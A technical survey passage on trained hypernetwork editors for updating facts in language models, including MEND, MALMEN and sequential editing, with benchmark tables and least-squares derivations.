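Rephrasings are harder to get. FEVER has none, and human-written ones cover only 30% of zsRE. De Cao and colleagues made 25 back-translations of each input, then removed any that the target network answered differently from the original. This filter removes bad translations, but it also removes good rephrasings that the network answered inconsistently, and an edit may be less likely to carry over to those.

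Training the editor on rephrasings helps even when they are imperfect. KnowledgeEditor's edits carried over to 82.7% of the FEVER rephrasings when it was trained without rephrasings, and to 95.3% when it was trained with them. On the human-written zsRE rephrasings, the figure rose from 92.1% to 94.5%. The edits preserved about the same share of other answers either way.

MEND's experiments on GPT-style models use a cruder substitute for paraphrases. The request is a Wikipedia passage with a ten-token continuation sampled from distilGPT-2, and the "rephrasing" is the same passage with up to half of its tokens cut from the beginning. Success on this test shows that an edit doesn't depend on the exact context, but is only weak evidence that the edit carries over to real paraphrases.

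Unrelated inputs are the easiest to find, because an input drawn at random is almost certainly unrelated to the edit. Mitchell and colleagues draw them from data similar to what the target network trained on, such as web text for GPT-J. But random inputs are too easy. After an edit that made a T5 model give Opel as the maker of the Astra, the model still gave the right makers for the Mustang, the Model S and the Wrangler, but it now gave Opel for the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. An editor whose unrelated input is, for example, a question about a soap opera gets little training in telling one car from another. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using closely related questions whose answers should stay the same as harder examples.

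### An editor learns the kinds of edit it trains on

MEND trains on rephrasings, so its loss doesn't reward an edit for also updating the consequences of a new fact. For example, if a model learns that Keir Starmer is the British prime minister, it should also be able to say which party the prime minister belongs to.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the training objective was responsible. Their method, PropMEND, replaces the rephrasing in MEND's loss with questions whose answers follow from the new fact. They compared PropMEND with MEND on Llama-3.2-1B, using RippleEdit, a dataset of facts and their consequences. They counted separately the questions whose answers don't appear in the edit's text, which a model can't answer by copying.

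The unedited model got 9.2% of them right. MEND got 8.2%, and training it on RippleEdit facts with rephrasings didn't change that. PropMEND edited the same layers and trained on the same facts, but got 19.3%. This is good evidence that MEND's objective, rather than its architecture, limited its score.

The absolute numbers are low, partly because many questions concern obscure people about whom a small model has no information. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second dataset in which invented people live in well-known countries. For example, a new fact might give the country where "Adam Jacobson" was born, and a question might ask for that country's currency. PropMEND got 64.0% right on the kinds of questions it had trained on, but only 17.7% in the hardest test with unfamiliar entities and relations. The editor had therefore learned something about how to carry a new fact through to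 its consequences, but mostly for the kinds of consequence in its training data.

An editor's training set is therefore part of its specification. An editor trained on birthplaces, for example, may not correct dates well.

### Which layers the editor may change

KnowledgeEditor's gates remove the need to search for suitable layers, but the editor has to cover every weight matrix in the target network except the embeddings. This makes the editor large, with 54 million parameters for a BERT model that has 110 million.

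MEND's user must choose which layers to edit in advance. Mitchell and colleagues chose the MLPs in the last blocks because earlier research suggested that they hold high-level concepts. They compared this with editing the attention matrices, which control how a transformer moves information between tokens, in the same blocks. Editing the MLPs worked better on all four large models. On GPT-J, edit success was 0.88 with the MLPs and 0.54 with attention, and on T5-XXL it was 0.89 and 0.78. This fits the idea that MLPs store facts, but Mitchell and colleagues note that the MLPs may do better because they contain most of a transformer's weights, which gives the editor more weights to change.

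Liu and colleagues found that lower layers worked better than MEND's default for edits meant to carry over to a fact's consequences, so the comparison doesn't show that the last blocks are the best ones. Moving PropMEND's edits from layers 10–12 of the 16-layer model to the layers they finally chose raised the score on RippleEdit from 19.3% to 22.4%. This may be because a later layer has fewer layers after it that can use the new fact. The choice of layers made much less difference here than the training objective, though.

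### One editor for each target network

A key or a value gradient is meaningful only in the network it comes from, so a new target network needs a new editor. De Cao and colleagues trained KnowledgeEditor on four graphics cards for about one day for BERT and three days for BART. Fine-tuning the two models for their tasks on the same hardware had taken ten minutes and three hours, respectively. MEND takes less compute to train, needing less than a day on one card even for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

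Training an editor makes sense for someone who expects to make many edits to one model. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an editor could in theory train on several networks at once to spread the computation across them, but they didn't try it.

### How well MEND worked in 2021

Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on four models that were large for the time. GPT-Neo and GPT-J had to continue Wikipedia passages with ten requested tokens, and two T5 models had to answer zsRE questions. Fine-tuning was limited to 100 steps. The table gives edit success and, for the GPT models, the rise in perplexity in brackets.

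| Method | GPT-Neo (2.7B) | GPT-J (6B) | T5-XL (2.8B) | T5-XXL (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 (0.195) | 0.80 (0.125) | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.40 (0.026) | 0.36 (0.109) | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.00 (0.137) | 0.01 (0.068) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.81 (0.057) | 0.88 (0.031) | 0.88 | 0.89 |

On GPT-J, more edits succeeded with MEND than with fine-tuning, and MEND did about a quarter as much damage to the model. KnowledgeEditor's failed edits still made the model worse at predicting text.

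The T5 results are less informative about side effects. Accuracy on other questions fell by at most about 0.001 with every method, even plain fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that these models weren't fully trained to answer questions, so each edit also trained them slightly on that task, which could hide some damage. The difference between MEND and fine-tuning on T5-XXL is too small to support a firm conclusion, because the experiments used a single random seed and reported scores on the validation data, part of which also determined when to stop training.

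On smaller models, the method of Sinitsin and colleagues, Editable Neural Networks, could compete too.

| Method | BERT, FEVER | BART, zsRE | distilGPT-2, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.29 (0.938) |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.17 (0.059) |
| Editable Neural Networks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 (0.094) |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.25 (0.595) |
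| MEND | >0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 (0.225) |

On distilGPT-2, Editable Neural Networks beat MEND on both measures. But this method retrains the target network, which may change the network's answers before anyone makes an edit and takes too much memory for the four larger models.

The trained editors' scores hardly differ in the zsRE column. Mitchell and colleagues tried a simple cache, which stores the edit and returns the stored answer when the network's internal state for a new input is similar enough to its state for the edited input. On zsRE, the cache scored above 0.99, slightly better than MEND, with the same loss of accuracy. On a harder version of the zsRE test, it scored 0.32 compared with MEND's 0.66, and on Wikipedia text it failed completely. A near-perfect score on standard zsRE is therefore weak evidence that an editor has learned anything sophisticated.

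MEND's edits to distilGPT-2 mostly failed when the editor's inputs were not normalized or when it started randomly instead of from the gradient. These edits also did more damage, raising perplexity by 0.370 without normalization and by 0.898 with a random start, compared with 0.225 for the full editor.

A variant that rewrites only the shorter of the two vectors at each layer takes less computation and performed better, with an edit success of 0.80, though perplexity rose by 0.593. Mitchell and colleagues considered it promising for models with over 100 billion parameters, where the two vectors together have nearly 100,000 entries but the shorter one has about 10,000.

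### Editing what a model says about pictures

The training loop needs only a loss for the desired change and a loss for everything that should stay the same, so it isn't limited to facts in text. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* applies it to models that answer questions about images. The training uses one loss for rephrasings and one for unrelated inputs in text alone, plus the same two for inputs with an image.

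LDKE adds two parts to MEND's editor. The first chooses the layers for each edit. It compares the probability of the requested answer just before and just after each MLP in the second half of the network, and picks the MLPs that raise it most. The second is a classifier, much like SERAC's, that decides for each new question whether to use the edited or the original weights.

One of the benchmarks, FGVEdit, contains several questions about the same image. The answers to some depend on the edited fact and should change, while the other answers should stay the same. The table shows the percentage of questions with the right outcome.

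| Target network | Method | Edited question | Related questions | Other questions about the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-OPT (2.7B) | MEND | 98.0 | 59.0 | 71.6 |
| | LDKE | 97.0 | 61.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-3 (4B) | MEND | 88.2 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| | LDKE | 95.2 | 53.2 | 65.2 |
| InternVL3.5 (8B) | MEND | 94.8 | 70.9 | 19.8 |
| | LDKE | 96.0 | 73.3 | 23.5 |

MEND, now five years old, still performs well in these tests. Models whose language part was fine-tuned answered only 13% to 28% of the related questions correctly. LDKE gains only 2 to 6 points on related questions. On InternVL3.5, both editors changed the answers to more than three quarters of the questions they should have left alone, even though LDKE has a classifier meant to prevent this.

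A separate comparison supports choosing the layers for each edit. On related questions, the last three layers gave 70.9%, layers picked by causal tracing 75.0%, and LDKE's choice 76.3%. The target network is given as Gemma-3, but the figures for the last three layers match the main results for MEND on InternVL3.5, so there is probably a mistake. On other questions about the image, the choice of layers made almost no difference: 19.7% of answers were unchanged with LDKE's choice and 19.8% with the last three layers. LDKE's advantage on these questions probably comes from its classifier, which isn't part of the weight change.

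### Editing stereotypes

Mitchell and colleagues had proposed in 2021 that MEND might also reduce toxic outputs. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, did something close to this with editor networks built like MEND's and MALMEN's. Their edit request is a pair of sentences, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". Neither sentence is the right answer. The edited model should find both equally probable, so the loss adds the KL divergences in both directions:

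$$L_d = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\tilde W}(x_{stereo})\,\|\,p_{\tilde W}(x_{anti})\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\tilde W}(x_{anti})\,\|\,p_{\tilde W}(x_{stereo})\big).$$

A meaningless version of the sentence ("Girls tend to be more fish than boys") serves as the unrelated input, and its probability should stay the same.

The test data come from StereoSet, a collection of such sentences. The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability, and the ideal is 50%. The language modeling score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a meaningful sentence a higher probability than the meaningless one, and it should stay high. The table shows the results for gender.

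| Model | Stereotype score before | After | Change in language modeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 65.6 | 49.4 | −8.8 |
| Gemma-2b | 69.3 | 48.6 | −4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 46.2 | −8.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 72.3 | 49.2 | −13.4 |

None of the three older methods that Xu and colleagues tried on Llama3-8B brought its gender score below 65%. Edits from a single editor trained on all three kinds of bias also brought the scores for race and religion closer to 50%.

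The scores somewhat overstate how well the method works. The editor computes its weight changes from batches of the test sentences, although the words in question don't occur in its training data. The main scores therefore mostly show that the editor can even out the model's preferences within pairs it is given. Xu and colleagues also report the best result among several choices of layers. A model can score 50% without being indifferent, if it strongly prefers the stereotype in half of the pairs and the opposite in the other half.

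The edits make the model considerably worse at language modeling, and the training loss may explain why. It keeps the probability of the meaningless sentence stable but does not stop both meaningful sentences from becoming less probable, which would even out their probabilities and lower the language modeling score. Xu and colleagues write that their edits have little or no effect on general abilities. This is roughly true of most of their benchmark results, but Llama3-8B's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%.

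## Applying thousands of edits at once

A trained editor is trained on the target network's original weights, and every edit moves the network further from them, so someone with thousands of corrections has a reason to make them all in a single weight change. Doing so also spreads the computation used to train the editor over more edits. Tan and colleagues designed MALMEN for this case.

MEND can also make several edits at once by adding up their weight changes. When Mitchell and colleagues tried this on BART with zsRE questions, edit success fell from 0.97 for 5 edits to 0.89 for 25, 0.78 for 75 and 0.67 for 125. On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that a MEND editor trained for single edits was already much worse at 6 simultaneous edits and had lost all its effect before 1,000.

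### Edits that act on each other's keys

Adding a matrix $S$ to a layer's weights shifts the layer's output for a key $u$ by $Su$. Suppose the editor returns a weight change $S_j$ for each token $j$, and let $d_j = S_ju_j$ be the shift it produces at that token's own key. If we add up all the weight changes, the output for the key $u_i$ shifts by

$$\sum_j S_ju_i = d_i + \sum_{j\neq i} S_ju_i.$$

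The first term is the shift required for the edit. The second comes from all the other edits and disappears only if their effects at $u_i$ are zero or cancel out. With 1,000 tokens, each key receives 999 of these extra shifts.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, so a weight change is a row of two numbers. The first edit has the key $(1,0)$ and should raise the output by 1. The second has the key $(1,1)$ and should lower it by 1. The editor returns $(1,0)$ for the first edit and $(-0.5,-0.5)$ for the second, and each works on its own. Their sum is $(0.5,-0.5)$, which raises the output for the first key by only 0.5. It doesn't change the output for the second key, because the first edit adds 1 there and the second subtracts 1.

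Tan and colleagues point out that an editor's weight changes each solve a different problem, so their sum may not solve any of them. Combining gradients works in ordinary training because the gradient from each batch is a noisy estimate of the average gradient over all the data, and combining several gives a better estimate.

Training an editor on batches of edits helps to some extent. When Tan and colleagues retrained MEND this way, its edit success on BART with 125 edits rose from 0.67 to 0.91, but the drop in accuracy on other questions also grew, from 0.012 to 0.040. They attribute both changes to their training loss, which gave protecting other answers a tenth of the weight that Mitchell and colleagues had used.

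### One matrix for all the edits

MALMEN uses the same editor network as MEND but keeps only the wanted shifts $d_j$. It puts the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$ and the wanted shifts as the columns of a matrix $D$, then looks for one matrix $S$ that comes as close as possible to producing all of them:

$$\min_S\; \|SU - D\|^2 + \lambda\|S\|^2.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The first term measures how far the actual shifts are from the wanted ones, and the second penalizes large weight changes. At the minimum, the gradient with respect to $S$ is zero:

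$$2(SU - D)U^{\top} + 2\lambda S = 0.$$

Collecting the terms with $S$ gives $S(UU^{\top} + \lambda I) = DU^{\top}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and therefore

$$S = DU^{\top}(UU^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

In the example,

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad UU^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad DU^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

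The table compares the solution with the sum.

| Method | Weight change | Shift at (1, 0) | Shift at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | | 1 | −1 |
| Sum of the separate changes | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Least squares, λ = 0 | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |
| Least squares, λ = 0.1 | (0.76, −1.60) | 0.76 | −0.84 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, both edits fall somewhat short, but the weight change is smaller. This tradeoff matters most when two edits have nearly the same key and need opposite shifts. If the second key were $(1, 0.01)$, the exact solution would be $(1,-200)$, which would lower the output for an unrelated key such as $(0,1)$ by 200. With $\lambda = 0.1$, no weight would change by more than about 0.1, but neither edit would take effect.

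The penalty also makes the equation solvable. $UU^{\top}$ has an inverse only if the keys span every direction, which requires at least as many keys as each key has entries. In BERT-base, the keys have 3,072 entries and each edit contributes one key, so with 512 edits infinitely many matrices produce the desired shifts equally well. Adding $\lambda$ to the diagonal makes the solution unique and favors a small weight change. When Tan and colleagues removed the penalty, training on BERT-base stopped with a singular-matrix error, meaning the matrix had no inverse. Training on GPT-2 ran without an error, but all three scores were 0%.

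Each layer has its own $\lambda$, learned along with the editor's weights. *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation and keeps $\lambda$ positive by learning its logarithm.

Unlike MEND, MALMEN cannot use the pseudo-key $\tilde u_j$ to choose the input direction of the weight update. The pseudo-key only scales the wanted shift, $d_j = -\alpha(\tilde u_j^{\top}u_j)\tilde\delta_j$. For a single token, the solution is $S = d\,u^{\top}/(\|u\|^2 + \lambda)$, so the input direction is that of the original key $u$.

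In the earlier worked example, the edited input had the key $(1,2)$ and the first output entry had to rise by 2. If $\lambda$ is zero, MALMEN's equation gives the same weight change for this edit as the plain gradient step. It also changes the output for the unrelated input $(2,0)$, which MEND's pseudo-key could avoid. If the batch also contains a request with the key $(2,0)$ that needs no shift in this entry, the least-squares solution is the one the MEND-style editor found. MALMEN's equation can therefore stop the edits in a batch from interfering with each other, but it doesn't account for inputs outside the batch, so the editor has to learn which shifts to supply to protect those inputs.

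### The same equation in MEMIT

MALMEN's equation is close to one that Meng and colleagues had derived for MEMIT. In the same notation, MEMIT's weight change is

$$S = DU^{\top}(C_0 + UU^{\top})^{-1}.$$

The matrix $C_0$ takes the place of MALMEN's $\lambda I$, which penalizes changes in all directions equally. $C_0$ is a multiple of the average of $uu^{\top}$ over a sample of keys $u$ that the layer receives on ordinary text. It therefore penalizes a change that would affect many ordinary inputs more than a change in a direction they rarely use.

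The two methods also compute the desired shifts differently. For each fact, MEMIT uses gradient descent to find a hidden vector that makes the network give the new answer. It then spreads the change over several layers, starting with the lowest and recomputing the keys after each one. MALMEN's editor computes the shifts for all layers in one pass. This is faster, but the keys are slightly outdated because changing one layer alters the inputs to the layers above it. Tan and colleagues argue that the outdated keys do little harm in practice. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes several layers at once, and editing more layers usually improves the results of both methods.

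### Training without running out of memory

MALMEN's training loss has the same two parts as MEND's, but memory becomes a problem with thousands of edits. MEND's training backpropagates from the edited network straight into the editor, so it has to store the editor's intermediate results for every token at every edited layer.

Tan and colleagues split this calculation into two stages that meet at the edited weights:

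1. The program runs the edit requests through the target network and stores a key and a value gradient for each relevant token and layer.
2. The editor computes the wanted shifts without storing its intermediate results. The program solves for $S$ at each layer and applies it.
3. The edited network processes the rephrasings and unrelated inputs in batches. For each edited layer, the program adds up the gradient $G$ of the training loss $L$ with respect to the edited weights.
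4. The program uses $G$ to compute how the loss depends on each wanted shift:

$$g_j = \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_j} = G\,(UU^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}u_j.$$

5. The editor processes the stored keys and value gradients again, in batches, and this time the program keeps the intermediate results. It back-propagates the sum $\sum_j g_j^{\top}d_j$ through the editor, treating each $g_j$ as a constant.

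By the chain rule, the sum in the last step has the same gradient with respect to the editor's weights as the real loss, apart from rounding, though the sum isn't a meaningful loss in itself.

$G$ has the same size as the weight matrix no matter how many edits there are, so the target network and the editor never have to be in the same calculation, and each can use whatever batch size fits in memory. Memory use grows with the number of edits mainly because the keys and value gradients have to be stored, which takes two vectors per token and layer. When Tan and colleagues increased the number of edits on GPT-2 from 32 to 8,192, memory use grew slowly, while MEND-style training soon exceeded the hardware's limit. Computing time still grows in proportion to the number of edits.

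### The experiments of 2023

Tan and colleagues tested MALMEN on BERT-base with FEVER and on GPT-2, T5-XL and GPT-J with zsRE. They compared it with fine-tuning and with a version of MEND that they had trained and tuned for simultaneous edits, which makes the comparison fairer than earlier ones. On BERT-base and GPT-2, MALMEN could make more than ten times as many edits as MEND with similar scores. On GPT-J, where they tested it with up to 16,384 edits, it could make more than a hundred times as many as MEND and also outperformed MEMIT. Its locality was sometimes below the best method's, but always by less than two percentage points.

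Making 16,384 edits on GPT-J took 12.25 hours with MALMEN, including training the editor, and 33.75 hours with MEMIT. This difference may come more from the software than from the methods. Meng and colleagues needed 7.44 hours for 10,000 edits with MEMIT, and at that rate 16,384 edits would take 12.2 hours, about as long as MALMEN took. Their program also searches for the hidden vectors one at a time, although the searches are "embarrassingly parallel". The two groups used different graphics cards and may have used different data, so the comparison is rough. MEMIT has no editor to train, so it doesn't need a large collection of example edits.

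The reported scores are the percentage of tokens that are correct, rather than of whole answers. After MALMEN's edits, T5-XL gave the launch date of the satellite Kosmos 611 as 28 September 1973 instead of the requested 28 November. It named a record label "Rawurban Noize Records" instead of "Suburban Noize Records", and on an unrelated question it changed New York City to "San York City". Such answers lower the score only a little because most of their tokens are right. On GPT-J with 8,192 edits, MALMEN's generalization was 92.8%. If every answer had four tokens and the errors were independent, 74% of the answers would be fully correct. The true figure is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in the same answers, but it can't be above 92.8% if all answers have the same length.

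Tan and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to find out which parts matter. The table shows the results with 512 edits, in percent.

| Variant | GPT-2: edit success | Generalization | Locality | BERT-base: edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALMEN | 99.7 | 96.1 | 16.5 | 93.0 | 85.8 | 89.5 |
| Summing instead of least squares | 52.2 | 50.7 | 17.0 | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.9 |
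| First MLP matrix instead of the second | 97.7 | 89.1 | 15.8 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 51.0 |
| All tokens instead of only answer tokens | 99.2 | 94.0 | 16.6 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 90.3 |

Summing cuts edit success on GPT-2 almost in half, which is strong evidence that the least-squares step accounts for most of MALMEN's advantage over MEND. Tan and colleagues also measured the cancellation directly, as the average of $\|Su_j - d_j\|/\|d_j\|$. In the two-key example, this average is 0.75 for the sum and 0 for the exact solution. On GPT-2, it was about a thousand times smaller with least squares than with summing.

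This second result is less informative than it looks, because least squares is designed to make these differences small. Training an editor with summing also doesn't push each $d_j$ to be correct on its own, since the loss depends only on the total.

The choice of matrix to edit mattered little on GPT-2 but a lot on BERT-base, where editing the first matrix of each MLP left all three scores near 50%, the level expected from guessing on true-or-false claims.

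The best choice of tokens depends on the number of edits. Using all tokens worked better on BERT-base with 512 edits. With 8,192 edits on GPT-J, it lowered edit success from 99.7% to 94.0% and generalization from 92.8% to 85.5%, and took 7.2 hours instead of 4.4. This is probably because each extra token adds a key as a column of $U$. When there are more keys than entries in each key, a single matrix generally can't produce the exact shift wanted for every key, only an approximation.

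### What a locality of 25% means

MALMEN's locality of 25.1% after 8,192 edits to GPT-J is close to the unedited model's score on a similar measure, which is only 27.0%. On that measure, Meng and colleagues got 26.6% after 10,000 edits with MEMIT. To get a more sensitive measure, Tan and colleagues used a version of T5-XL already fine-tuned on Natural Questions, the source of their unrelated questions.

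Edits can do harm even when the edited model scores about the same as the unedited one. Suppose a model answers 27 out of 100 unrelated questions correctly. If an editor leaves those 27 answers alone and replaces the other 73 with different wrong answers, accuracy is still 27%. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* and, like De Cao and colleagues, count the share of answers that stay the same instead. By their measure, this editor scores 27%, while one that changes nothing scores 100%.

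### MALMEN in later comparisons

MALMEN has since become a standard baseline for large batches. Its results are rather different in two comparisons on zsRE. The table shows edit success in percent. The newer method is Gu and colleagues' HORSE in the first three rows and *EMSEdit* in the others.

| Edits | Target network | MEND | MEMIT | MALMEN | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | GPT-J | 0.2 | 86.2 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
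| 8,000 | LLaMA-2 (7B) | 2.6 | 59.6 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| 8,000 | Mistral (7B) | 1.9 | 62.2 | 93.0 | 92.3 |
| 16,384 | GPT-J | 0.0 | – | 46.1 | 82.7 |
| 16,384 | Llama-3 (8B) | 0.0 | – | 69.3 | 84.2 |
| 16,384 | Gemma-2 (9B) | 23.6 | – | 78.8 | 96.6 |

In the test with 8,000 edits, MALMEN clearly beats MEMIT and makes the edits about as well as HORSE. The test may understate MEMIT's ability, since Meng and colleagues had reported 96.7% for it on GPT-J with 10,000 edits. HORSE's main advantage is locality, which was 60.2% on LLaMA-2 against MALMEN's 45.8%. HORSE keeps the hypernetwork and the least-squares equation but removes the part of each layer's desired shifts that points in the same direction as the previous layer's. Without this step, locality fell by only 2.2 points, so most of the improvement must come from other changes, such as a different training loss.

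MALMEN's 46.1% on GPT-J is surprising, because Tan and colleagues had reported strong results with the same model, number of edits and edited layers. The amount of training may explain the difference. Each training step uses a whole batch of new edits, so larger batches leave fewer steps. With 4,096 edits per batch, the training data in the *EMSEdit* experiments lasted for 39 steps, and MALMEN was still improving at the end. With 16,384 edits per batch, the same data would last for fewer than ten steps. *EMSEdit* needed only one training step to beat MALMEN's best results.

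Much of that gain seems to come from a second editing step, which uses a gradient recomputed after the first weight change. When MALMEN also took two steps, its average score over several tests rose by about 10%, and its results on batches were similar to *EMSEdit*'s. The second step made more edits succeed but also changed more of the model's other answers.

*EMSEdit* also replaces the loss on unrelated inputs with a penalty on the size of the weight change. Computing that loss took 29% of the training time for batches. De Cao and colleagues had found in 2021 that limiting the size of a weight change did little to protect other answers.

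The results on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 statements paired with false replacements such as "Michael Jordan plays baseball", are consistent with that. With 8,192 edits on Llama-3, locality was 57.8% for EMSEdit and 78.4% for MALMEN. Other causes besides the penalty are possible, though, because MALMEN with two steps also lost locality on this dataset.

In Gu and colleagues' test with 8,000 edits, MALMEN's edit success was much lower on CounterFact than on zsRE for two of the three models. On CounterFact, it was 62.4% on GPT-J, compared with 95.5% for MEMIT, and 46.0% on LLaMA-2, compared with 53.2%. MALMEN did better than MEMIT only on Mistral, with 94.9% compared with 63.6%. The claim in the MALMEN paper that it outperforms MEMIT therefore holds for zsRE but not in general.

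CounterFact may be too small to train an editor reliably for such large batches. If 8,000 of its statements are used for testing, the rest are enough for only one full training batch. MEMIT doesn't have this problem because it doesn't train an editor. However, the size of CounterFact doesn't explain the good result on Mistral.

Gu and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2's other abilities after 8,000 zsRE edits. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, MALMEN lowered the model's score from 81.5 to 34.7, while MEMIT left it almost unchanged at 81.2. On CommonQA, a set of common-sense questions, the score fell from 32.8 to 29.8 with MALMEN and to 20.2 with MEMIT. These scores may not be fully reliable, because the unedited model got only 13.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives about 25%.

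*Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit for editors such as MEND and PropMEND at around 1,000 facts, after which the model tends to become unstable. MALMEN's results on zsRE show that gradient-based editors can handle well over 1,000 edits if they combine them differently. However, Wan and colleagues argue that any method that stores all its edits in a fixed set of weights will eventually run out of capacity, and that each additional edit disturbs the network a little more.

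The MeG method adds a single neuron to the network and generates new weights for it for each question. A small classifier first checks whether the question concerns an edited fact, and if it doesn't, MeG sets the neuron's weights to zero. In tests with 1,024 to 10,000 edits on Phi-2, GPT-J and Llama-3, MeG scored higher overall than MALMEN every time, and its lead grew with the number of edits.

MeG takes more computation than MALMEN, both to make the edits and to run the edited network. It fits a separate set of neuron weights to each fact, then trains a diffusion model (a network that turns random noise into data in many small steps) to reproduce those weights. The diffusion model then has to run for 50 steps before the network can answer a question about an edited fact, whereas a network edited with MALMEN runs as fast as it did before.

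## Editing the same model repeatedly

Corrections often arrive one at a time, and a model's owner may not want to wait to collect a large batch. In sequential editing, each weight change applies to a network that earlier edits have altered.

The first trained editors could hardly edit the same model repeatedly. Hase and colleagues trained a KnowledgeEditor on single zsRE edits to BART-base, and 94.3% of its single edits succeeded. After it made ten edits in a row, the network gave the requested answer to an average of only 0.1% of the ten questions and kept 0.05% of its other answers. With well-tuned gradient descent, the success rate fell only from 99.4% for single edits to 82.7% after ten.

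### Why the editor stops working

An editor learns from the keys and value gradients of one fixed network. Once an edit changes a layer, the layers above it receive different keys, and the value gradients change too. MEND also normalizes both with averages from the original network, which fit less well as edits accumulate. The editor then receives inputs unlike any in its training, and its weight changes have effects that were never evaluated during training. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit for such editors at around 100 edits.

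A later edit can also undo an earlier one, even if each works at first. In the batch example, the output should rise by 1 for the key $(1,0)$ and fall by 1 for the key $(1,1)$. If the edits are made in sequence, the first adds $(1,0)$ to the weights, which also raises the output for $(1,1)$ by 1. The second edit then has to lower that output by 2. If it changes the weights only along its own key, it adds $(-1,-1)$, and the total change is $(0,-1)$. The output for $(1,1)$ is now correct, but the output for $(1,0)$ is back to its original value. Adding $(0,-2)$ instead would have preserved both edits, but the editor doesn't receive the earlier keys, so it has no direct way to find this update.

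The total weight change also tends to grow with repeated edits. The sum of 8,000 changes, each of length 1, has a length of about 89 if they point in unrelated directions and 8,000 if they all point the same way. The growth can speed up, because a damaged network may produce larger gradients, which can lead the editor to make larger changes.

Wang and colleagues made 20,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, one at a time. With the existing methods they tested, scores on most general language tests dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. By then the network was also losing the first 500 edits.

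### Training on chains of ten edits

Hase and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by training the editor on networks it had already edited. The program draws $r$ requests, makes the first edit and computes the usual training loss. It then makes the second edit to the edited network, and so on. The editor minimizes the sum of the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{seq}(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\mathcal{L}(\phi;\, x_i, y_i, W_i), \qquad W_i = W_{i-1} + \Delta_\phi(x_i, y_i, W_{i-1}).$$

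Here $\phi$ stands for the editor's weights and $\Delta_\phi$ for the weight change it computes.

Back-propagating through the whole chain would take memory for every intermediate network. Hase and colleagues therefore treat $W_{i-1}$ as a constant, so the gradient runs only through the latest edit and memory use doesn't grow with $r$. The drawback is that training doesn't penalize an edit for making later ones harder. Each loss also covers only the current request and its accompanying data, so no term directly rewards the editor for preserving earlier edits.

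The table shows the results, in percent, after ten edits in a row. The target networks are BART-base for zsRE and Wikidata5m (facts about people) and RoBERTa-base for FEVER. Each has only about 100 million parameters.

| Data | Method | Requests answered as asked | Other answers kept | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Gradient descent | 82.7 | 40.5 | −2.4 |
| | Editor trained on single edits | 0.1 | 0.05 | −21.0 |
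| | Editor trained on chains of ten | 87.6 | 47.2 | −1.7 |
| Wikidata5m | Gradient descent | 56.8 | 26.4 | −4.0 |
| | Editor trained on single edits | 0.0 | 0.0 | −10.1 |
| | Editor trained on chains of ten | 58.3 | 27.8 | −3.6 |
| FEVER | Gradient descent | 92.8 | 91.9 | +1.2 |
| | Editor trained on single edits | 74.1 | 39.9 | −27.1 |
| | Editor trained on chains of ten | 91.3 | 70.3 | −12.0 |

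Training the editor on chains of edits prevented it from failing on zsRE. Accuracy hardly fell, although more than half of the other answers still changed. Most of these changes probably replaced one wrong answer with another, since single edits also changed wrong answers far more often than right ones.

The editor's gains over gradient descent are small, though, and it did much more damage on FEVER. It was also worse than gradient descent on a second true-or-false dataset. The comparison doesn't include MEND, and ten edits are very few for someone who has to maintain a model for years.

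### Treating the chain as reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Li and colleagues describe sequential editing in these terms in their method, RLEdit:

- The state is the network's current weights together with the new request. The editor receives it in the form of the fine-tuning gradient.
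- The action is the weight change.
- The policy is the editor, with its trainable weights.
- The reward is the negative of the training loss after the edit.

The reward for edit $t$ has three parts:

$$r_t = -\Big(L_{base,t} + L_{back,t} + \eta\,\|\Delta_t\|^2\Big).$$

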